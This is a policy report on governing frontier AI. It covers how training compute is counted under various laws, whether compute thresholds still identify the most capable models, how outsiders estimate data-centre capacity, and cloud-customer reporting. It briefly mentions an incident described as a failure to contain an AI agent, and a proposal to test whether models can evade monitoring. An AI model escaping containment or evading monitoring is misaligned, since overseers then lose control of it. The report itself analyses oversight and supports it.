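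| Training a teacher model | Exclude | Silent | Silent | Include, unless the teacher was free and open |
| Earlier models whose weights the new model uses | Include; separate rules if another company modifies the model | Include the original training run | Include if trained further together | Exclude if free and open |
| Recomputation | Exclude | Silent | Exclude | Include |
| Permitted error | 30% | None stated | Simplifications below 5% | Documented, reasonable estimates |

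The differences can decide whether a law applies. Suppose the developer of the invented model spent 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on the main training run and another 0.6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. It also spent 0.3 × 10^25 running a larger, unreleased model to generate private training data, and 0.7 × 10^25 on versions it abandoned. Training the larger model had taken 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's rules give a total of 3.3 × 10^25. The Forum's give 3.0 × 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^25 if they cover synthetic data. Casper and colleagues' principles give 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. Under SB 53 the total is at least 3.0 × 10^25, but the statute does not specify whether the remaining items count, so one could argue for any figure up to 1.1 × 10^26.

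The Commission's narrow count stays close to the compute that went into one model, which helps in comparing models. A broad count is more informative about the company. A developer that can train a large teacher model and abandon several versions has more resources than a competitor with only enough compute for the final training run. Someone assessing concentration of power would want the items listed separately, because a single total doesn't show that difference.

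Casper and colleagues propose this kind of itemised report, modelled on financial accounts. Some researchers already publish something similar for small projects. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discloses about 61,000 hours of H100 time for its experiments, including about 1,000 hours for failed runs, calibration and pilots in the original study. It lists another 3,500 hours for generating tasks and training environments. For queries to closed commercial models, it gives only the cost, about $2,800.

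Customers usually cannot see how much compute a commercial model used to answer their queries, but they know what they were charged. This is one reason Casper and colleagues want laws to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one would trigger the law.

### Who could check

An auditor with full access could compare the token count in the training logs, the model's size in the model file, and the cluster's scheduling logs, which record which chips ran the job and for how long. For the invented training run, the scheduling logs should total about 17 million chip-hours. If the developer rented the chips at $2 an hour each, the cloud provider's invoices should come to about $34 million. At the H100 power draw that Sastry and colleagues used, the servers would have consumed up to about 21 gigawatt-hours of electricity, excluding cooling.

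An auditor could confirm cloud invoices and power bills with the suppliers that issued them, though a company that trains in its own data centres has no cloud invoice. An invoice usually covers a whole account, and a power bill covers a whole site, so the auditor still needs the developer's logs to find out which model the chips were working on, at least until the hardware meters that some researchers propose are available.

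Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also launched a whistleblower tool, through which someone who has seen the logs could provide evidence of a miscount.

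Journalists, independent researchers and competitors have no such access. Providers send their notifications, including the compute figure and the method used to calculate it, through a confidential EU platform. An outsider may learn from announcements how many chips a company bought or how large a cluster it built, and can sometimes find a token count in a technical report. The scheduling logs, invoices and site power bills stay with the developer and its suppliers.

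## Do compute thresholds still pick out the most capable models?

An accurate count of a model's training compute helps an assessor only if compute still tracks capability. By late 2026 that link had weakened badly. Anthropic disclosed in December that some of the year's most advanced models fall below the 10^26 threshold in American state laws, while forecasters expect dozens of other models to exceed it. Compute thresholds can still serve the narrower purpose that their most careful defenders proposed.

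### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute was the best available way to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. It correlates with capability, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can in principle verify it. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to a notification, then to tests and a risk assessment. The test results, not the compute figure, should determine what precautions the developer must take. They called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

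A compute threshold can be applied to a planned model, whereas a capability test needs a finished one. A threshold also lets thousands of small developers know, at almost no cost, that the law does not apply to them. Caputo (2025) explains that the approach suited its time because developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first, data-heavy stage of training. Regulators could therefore track chips and energy to see who was advancing and roughly how far.

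A compute threshold can flag many harmless models without causing serious problems, since their developers only have to complete some paperwork. Missing a very capable model is more serious because nobody then has to examine it.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, predicted that kind of failure in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers overestimated anyone's ability to predict which skills appear at which scale. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a far larger open model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the parameter formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a fifth of the 3.8 × 10^24 used for Falcon.

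Heim and Koessler could accept that example, since both models were far below any legal threshold. They disagreed with Hooker about how often the same thing would happen at the frontier, and in 2024 there was little evidence either way.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, posted the same statement on X and added that many of the models used considerably less.

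According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's detailed account of the post, Kaplan also predicted that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development. Companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the amount used in a single training run has become a poor indicator of how capable the resulting model is.

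The disclosure would mean much less if the figure covered only pretraining, because California's count also includes reinforcement learning. McCandlish has reportedly clarified that the figure does include post-training, the stages after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that links to the clarification. Compute used for synthetic data, teacher models and abandoned versions is a separate question, and including it under the broadest counting rules could still put some of these models over the threshold.

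Anthropic gave an upper limit for "most" of its models and did not name them. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26, and guessed that the models under the limit include several versions of Claude Opus. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26. To fit the disclosure, Nesov now supposes that Anthropic used half as many chips as first assumed and a number format that runs at half the speed, which together cut the total to about 7.5 × 10^25. Nesov, a well-informed outsider, had apparently overestimated the compute by a factor of four, enough to put the models on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

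Outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's statement either. It comes from the company being assessed and reflects well on that company, which believes its training is more efficient than its competitors'. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information hurts Anthropic competitively, and used the information to argue for a rule that would probably cover more of Anthropic's own models.

### On either side of the line

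A hypothetical company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. In 2026 it releases a more capable successor trained with only 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Both models are above 10^25, so the EU's AI Act presumes that both pose systemic risk. California treats them differently. The company is a frontier developer there because it "has trained" a frontier model, according to the statutory text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The definition has no expiry date, so one large training run seems to be enough to keep the company in that category. But the duty to publish a report on release applies only to frontier models, so the company would have had to publish one for the older, weaker model but not for its successor.

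A competitor that built an equally capable model without exceeding 10^26 operations would not legally count as a frontier developer, so it would have no duties under SB 53 and would not have to file New York's disclosure statement. Someone using the state filings to identify who holds frontier capability would find the first company but miss its competitor.

McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, treats the incident, which began with OpenAI, as a failure to contain an AI agent that exposed flaws in both the regulatory structure and the laboratories' own security. McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training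 data, so OpenAI would have to confirm how much compute was used to train the model involved.

### Why a given amount of compute now goes further

Better training methods account for much of the change. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models on a common scale of capability, even when the models had not taken the same tests, and then compared how much compute successive models needed to reach the same level. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. If a certain capability takes an amount of compute C today, then

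compute needed after t years = C / 6^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP would require about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The requirement would fall tenfold in log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about fifteen months. After that, developers could achieve a capability that once required enough compute to reach the American threshold while staying below the European one.

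The sixfold figure is an uncertain average. Estimates like this depend on the starting point, because later developers look unusually efficient when compared with one that wasted compute. The gains may also be smaller for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little or not at all in small training runs and more as compute grows. In Davidson's example, which uses made-up numbers, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. To the extent that this holds, a threshold still separates frontier developers from hobbyists and most university laboratories, even if it no longer separates the leaders from each other.

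The size of the remaining gap matters most for proposed international agreements that would monitor only large clusters. backslashN worried that capable models might soon need so little compute that unmonitored clusters could train them. Nesov replied that this depends on which capabilities people worry about. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient (both figures are guesses), a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

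Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between compute and capability in another way. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one unreleased model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It reflects a broad range of abilities, and a laboratory can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits for pretraining loss and not cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

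In a response post, Kaplan used OpenAI's own figures to show how much loss misses as an indicator of capability, while still considering it far better than total training compute. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures are as 机器之心 reported them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
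|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so their figures are not comparable. Within OpenAI's series, GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but were 22 points apart in capability. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

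These cases show that two models with nearly the same pretrained base can differ widely in capability. Capability therefore depends heavily on how a developer divides its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which a single total does not show. The cases do not directly refute compute thresholds, because they compare models by loss rather than compute, and the legal counts include reinforcement learning.

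Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a series of posts titled *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration was really OpenAI's and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. If so, a new method can change the order of the leading developers within months, and an annual register of training compute would be slow to show it.

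None of the thresholds count the compute used to run a finished model, though more of it can improve the model's performance. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested AI agents on simulated attacks against computer networks. Performance improved by up to 59% when the agents could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and the person running the agent needed no special skill. Two organisations with identical copies of a model are therefore not equally powerful if one can afford ten times as much computing time. An assessor interested in imbalances of power would miss this difference by relying on a training threshold, wherever legislators set it.

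### Too many models above the line

As chips improve and investment grows, developers well behind the frontier will also cross fixed thresholds that only the leaders could once reach. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes this "scope creep" as a reason for California's annual review of its definitions.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% ranges), with more new models crossing each year than the year before. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, about two years after GPT-4 became the first. It projected about ten above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

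The projections for 10^26 are hard to check because a current count would depend on outside estimates of training compute, which Kaplan says have typically been too high for Anthropic's models. The number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 may well be smaller than published lists suggest. Regulators would then have fewer models to oversee, but the threshold would miss some of the best models in the world.

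A threshold of 10^26 operations can miss a leading developer's efficiently trained model while capturing a weaker model that took more compute to train. By 2028, an assessor could have a register of a hundred models that lacks several of the most capable ones.

### Models that only their developers can use

The December disclosures also gave a rare look at unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include three, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Kaplan confirmed that Anthropic was already using the November model internally and that it was the strongest model in use there.

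OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic reported a capability score of 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra but had no score for the unreleased model. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations and its own in their best internal configurations, so the comparison favours Claude.

Anyone who judged these companies by their products in November 2026 would have underestimated both, and a compute threshold might not have corrected the mistake. California's reporting duty on internal use covers only *frontier* models, which the law defines by training compute, and Anthropic has not published the training compute of its three unreleased models. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, a company could use the most capable model internally without having to report it to California.

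### Proposed repairs

One option is to lower the threshold. Anthropic supported 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of the others. The change would cover models such as the hypothetical successor above, and limiting it to large companies would avoid burdening the many smaller developers that will soon pass 10^25. The fix would be temporary, because if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of progress.

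Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes. Kumar and Manning tested a version that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and their median forecast was that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would solve the problem of growing numbers, but the threshold would rise with the developer that uses the most compute, which could leave an efficient developer further below it. A run of 2 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26, and the Claude models that are now below 10^26 would be even further from it. The regulator would also need a reliable figure for the largest run.

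Kaplan proposes keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and combining it with general capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rule based on capability scores would be harder to evade than one based on loss. A developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, because customers don't choose models by their loss, but to look weak on a broad set of tests it would have to offer a worse product or lie.

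Testing capability directly is the most attractive repair in principle, because capability is what an assessor of power wants to know about, but it is hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Results also depend on how the tester sets up the model, as the comparison between Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra shows. Outside testers also need access to models that are not on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This would help if the evaluators could publish what they find.

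*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposed basing legal duties on the developer's characteristics, such as its spending on AI research and development, rather than on those of the model. The rules could then cover all of a qualifying company's important activities, including its use of unreleased models, regardless of how much compute any single training run used.

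A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, is one example of such a definition. Its measures of size include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training that uses more than 10^26 operations. The company must also control a system that exceeds a capability threshold, which a new state commission would define (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Without the capability condition, a definition based on spending would include companies that have spent a great deal on mediocre models.

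Another option is to look at a company's total research compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling compute alone would speed up progress by about 37%. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that this share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute the company would have given its newly productive researchers, and concludes that this favours rules on research compute. The exact exponents are open to dispute, but research compute is a practical measure for an assessor because a company needs a great many chips to discover how to train a single model more efficiently.

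Company-level rules would miss a small firm that had obtained a copy of a powerful model's weights, and a spending test would not fit a government laboratory easily. An assessor could use the rules to decide whom to question, but not to establish who holds frontier capability. Even so, they look like the best replacement for a compute threshold as a first filter, because auditors already know how to check spending and the companies at the frontier are few, rich and fairly easy to identify. Training compute could then become one of the facts a covered company has to report about every major model, rather than the test of whether it has to report at all.

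Policymakers are proposing outside testing of AI models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends state standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. In Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and public use, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also let the government's AI testing centre require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three serious bills, alongside the new MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, and report that none would override stronger state laws.

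Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability will fall about fifteenfold in that time. A compute threshold fixed when the bill passed would then be badly out of date before anyone had to comply with it.

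## What do governments and outsiders know about data centres?

A company can finish a training run without outsiders noticing, but a large data centre is hard to hide because of the size and power needs that Sastry and colleagues described. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. That is fast for construction, but it still gives outsiders many months to watch the work.

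Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse in a satellite image: cooling units with large fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and usually an electrical substation nearby. By counting and measuring this equipment, an analyst can estimate how many chips the building could hold.

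### What officials collect

The most direct official record would have come from Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that also covered training runs. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, that is

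10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

The order did not specify a number format, and with 8-bit numbers about half as many chips would have been enough.

Few sites were that large at the time. Epoch AI's list of record holders puts Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, overtook it in September with 100,000. The White House said in early 2024 that companies now had to report such clusters, but published no list of them. The requirement ended in January 2025, along with the order.

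Existing official reporting is mostly about electricity. In the European Union, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report to a central database since 2024. They give the site's owner, operator and location, its energy and water use, and a measure of its server capacity. They do not have to list their AI chips or name their customers, so an official with access to the database could learn who runs a large site and how much power its computers draw, but not whose model they are training. The public sees only totals for each country and for the Union, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt from reporting.

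The United States is still setting up its own survey. Congress created the forerunner of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, in 1976, during a period of supply restrictions (ARI, *Information is Power*, 2026). The agency's interest in data centres still comes from their demand for power. In March 2026 it started three voluntary pilot studies, for which it identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It asked each company about at least one site.

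In April 2026, Senator Warren's office announced that there would be a mandatory national survey of data centres' energy use (*Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026). The EIA formally proposed the survey on 27 November. According to the trade site Voltgrid News, the notice does not list the questions or state whether companies must respond (*EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026).

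The survey would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, and the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year. One megawatt is enough for only about 690 H100 chips, based on the server power that Sastry and colleagues used and Epoch AI's allowance for other equipment, so the survey would reach far smaller clusters than the 2023 order did. It would also count a campus whose buildings share power and cooling, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026).

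But the agency would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law also allows the answers to be used only for statistics, so a regulator could not use a company's response to check its other claims. The answers would also be old, because the 2027 survey would ask about 2026.

Utilities and grid operators will soon have to report more too. Congress approved a large energy-permitting bill on 1 December (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*). The bill would require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centres separately, according to a Senate fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). But a utility's total may combine dozens of sites.

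A list of individual sites is more likely to come from PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states. In July, it proposed a registry of large electricity users so that it could cut their supply during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities to register customers that use 50 megawatts or more. After allowing for cooling and other overheads, 50 megawatts can power roughly 25,000 to 29,000 H100s, about a quarter of the 2023 order's threshold.

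The registry could also help separate real projects from announcements if PJM kept it up to date. The Energy Department told regulators in October that continuously tracking whether a project enters service, shrinks or is cancelled would help charge the right customers for new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). An assessor would want the same information, because companies announce far more capacity than they have running.

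None of these schemes, as publicly described, would record both the AI chips at a site and the tenants using them. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-known national estimate of data centres' electricity use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory modelled even this estimate from equipment shipments and assumptions about how much power each device uses, rather than from a count of sites.

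### Estimating a site from outside

Epoch AI's database lists individual sites, with an estimate of the computing power at each. The group finds the sites through news reports, company announcements, other databases and satellite images, and sometimes by accident. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in Ohio, its researchers found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

Once they have a location, they look for permits and company statements. A data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Backup capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to run at full load. The researchers therefore also estimate power from the cooling equipment:

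power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products estimates each unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans.

The next step is to estimate the number of chips from the building's power, which depends on the type of chip. A building with 100 megawatts for computing could run about 69,000 H100s or about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That many B200s would be as fast as roughly 120,000 H100s. Epoch AI seldom knows which chips a site has. It usually infers them from its estimates of what the owner was buying one quarter earlier, although sales records don't show where smuggled chips end up.

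The group reports that where it could check the cooling model's estimates against another figure, such as a known number of chips, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects 80% of its estimates of the power available for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For the 100-megawatt building, that gives a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts, not counting any mistake about the chips.

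Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It calculates this share by comparing the sites it has found with the total number of chips sold. Outsiders can therefore use chip sales to estimate roughly how much compute is missing from the database, even if they don't know where it is.

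Much of the missing half isn't secret, but the database concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. It also misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a lot of compute.

Unlike filings, satellites can cover data centres outside the assessor's jurisdiction. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world. American and European reporting duties would not have produced that comparison.

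### A permit and a photograph in Omaha

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, allows a direct comparison of an official document with an outside estimate. In an aerial image of one building, Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model put the total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document for the site gives the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversions, one "ton" of cooling takes three gallons a minute and removes 4,396 watts of heat:

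144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%. This is encouraging because the permit relies on information from the company, while anyone can count the fans in the photograph. But Epoch AI tuned its cooling model using reference data from known sites. If Omaha was one of them, the match is weaker evidence of how well the model would work elsewhere.

Both sources also cover only cooling. Under Epoch AI's usual assumptions for Google, the building would have between 175 and 210 megawatts for its computers. Neither the permit figure nor the photograph shows how many of those computers contain AI chips.

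Outside estimates agree less closely at other sites. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that Oracle and OpenAI are developing, Epoch AI made six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its researchers at first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They caught the mistake because it was so large, and could have missed a smaller one. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to assess because they have no obvious external fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

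Expert groups can also reach different conclusions about the same site. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, reports that Epoch AI ranked Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach 1 gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. An outsider would struggle to settle the disagreement. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI publishes its methods, but the Federation found that they lack detail on how to analyse the satellite images.

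### Who has the compute

One way to estimate a company's share of the world's AI compute is to add up the compute at the data centres it uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) combines such site estimates with spending figures and leaked or published statements. It concludes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

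| Company | Main evidence | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own figure of 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | An internal OpenAI memo that estimated 1.4 gigawatts; cloud spending; the New Carlisle campus | 1 million or more |
| xAI | Its two Colossus sites in Memphis, plus smaller ones | 600,000 to 700,000 |

These figures add up to about 3.4 million, and Epoch AI's best guess is that the true total was below 4 million. The world total is just as uncertain, because chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then but buyers take time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the three companies had about 21%. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and their share was 28%.

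The figures in the table are far from verified. OpenAI's total is based mainly on the company's own disclosure, with some independent support from press reports that it spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which lead to a similar estimate. Part of the evidence on Anthropic is a rival's guess. Outsiders can check xAI's figure most easily, because most of its compute was at two well-studied sites.

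The compute available to Google's and Meta's frontier laboratories is harder to estimate. Together the two companies owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google rents much of its share to cloud customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI guesses that the laboratories used about half of what the companies owned. It cannot tell whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, even though Google owned about a quarter of the world total. Even counting Google's and Meta's laboratories, the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total.

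Compute was therefore less concentrated than the attention on these companies might suggest, but that is changing quickly. In Epoch AI's simplest illustration, two leaders that start with 20% of the world's compute between them and grow a third faster than the world as a whole would have about 80% within five years. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter was growing only about 2.5-fold a year, so the two companies' share has probably risen since the end of 2025.

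Individual sites are growing even faster than chip sales. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. The record for power capacity grew more slowly, doubling every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. An analyst who measured only electricity would therefore underestimate how quickly the largest sites are gaining computing power. A yearly survey would also lag badly, because the largest site's computing capacity could more than triple from one reference year to the next.

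### What capacity leaves out

Colossus 1 shows that it is hard to tell from a building who is using it. xAI built the site and used it for its own models. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal required no change to the roof, though it was passing more than half of the capacity xAI had in Memphis at the end of 2025 to a competitor.

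The list of record-holding sites now shows Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in its 2024 entries, when xAI was running it, so someone who read the list as history would credit the wrong company. Renting the site to Anthropic also gives xAI, now part of SpaceX, some power over a direct rival, though satellite images can't show how much.

Such deals are common, and the companies often keep them secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of these machines from abroad, so a site's location doesn't always show who is using it. Cloud providers do know who their tenants are.

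Some compute has no single holder even when all the facts are known. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips might raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%. OpenAI takes part of the revenue but does not control the machines, so an assessor has to decide whether holding compute means profiting from it or being able to switch it off.

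A site's power capacity is also weak evidence of what its chips are used for. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is 60% to 80% of a site's capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Power use in that range could come from a laboratory training its next model, a cloud company answering customers' requests, or Meta ranking videos.

An observer also can't safely treat each site as a separate cluster. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work together. A satellite image shows the buildings, but not how much data moves between them. The 2023 executive order defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, so two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would have counted, at 16-bit precision, as two clusters below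 the threshold.

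## What must cloud providers know and report about their customers?

A company that rents out AI chips knows who pays for them, how many each customer uses and for how long, because it needs this information for billing. It can usually collect it without seeing the customer's data or model. A cloud provider could therefore identify the tenant of a site such as Colossus 1, while a satellite image can't show this. But no US federal rule requires providers to report their largest American customers. The newest duty, in force since 19 November 2026, concerns customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

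### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would keep records on large customers, help secure AI systems, verify some of what customers do, and cut off those who broke the rules. The phrase "know your customer" comes from banking, where banks have long had to identify their account holders.

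Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100 chips for 90 days. The provider bills it for 4.32 million chip-hours. If every chip had run at its full 16-bit speed throughout, the total would be

4.32 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

No 16-bit training run on those chips alone could have been larger. An official could reject a claim that the customer had used them to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, since even training with 8-bit numbers would only double the ceiling. The official couldn't use the bill to confirm a smaller figure, though. At 40% utilisation the chips would have performed about 6.2 × 10^24 operations, which the customer might have used to train one model, run a hundred small experiments or answer users' requests. The official would also need the bills from every other provider the customer used.

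A company separate from the AI developer keeps these records and has a financial reason to get them right, but it has sometimes invested in the developer. Amazon and Google both rent chips to Anthropic and have invested in it, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI.

### The unfinished identification rule

US officials first wanted to identify cloud customers to catch foreign hackers, who had been renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

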